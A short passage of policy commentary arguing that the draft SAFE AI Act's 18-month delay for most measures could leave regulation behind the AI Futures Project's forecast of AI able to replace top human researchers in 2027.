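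Even if Congress passed a safety law quickly, it might come too late for people who hold the risk-focused frame. The draft SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt AI development, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would take effect in September 2028, while the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027.
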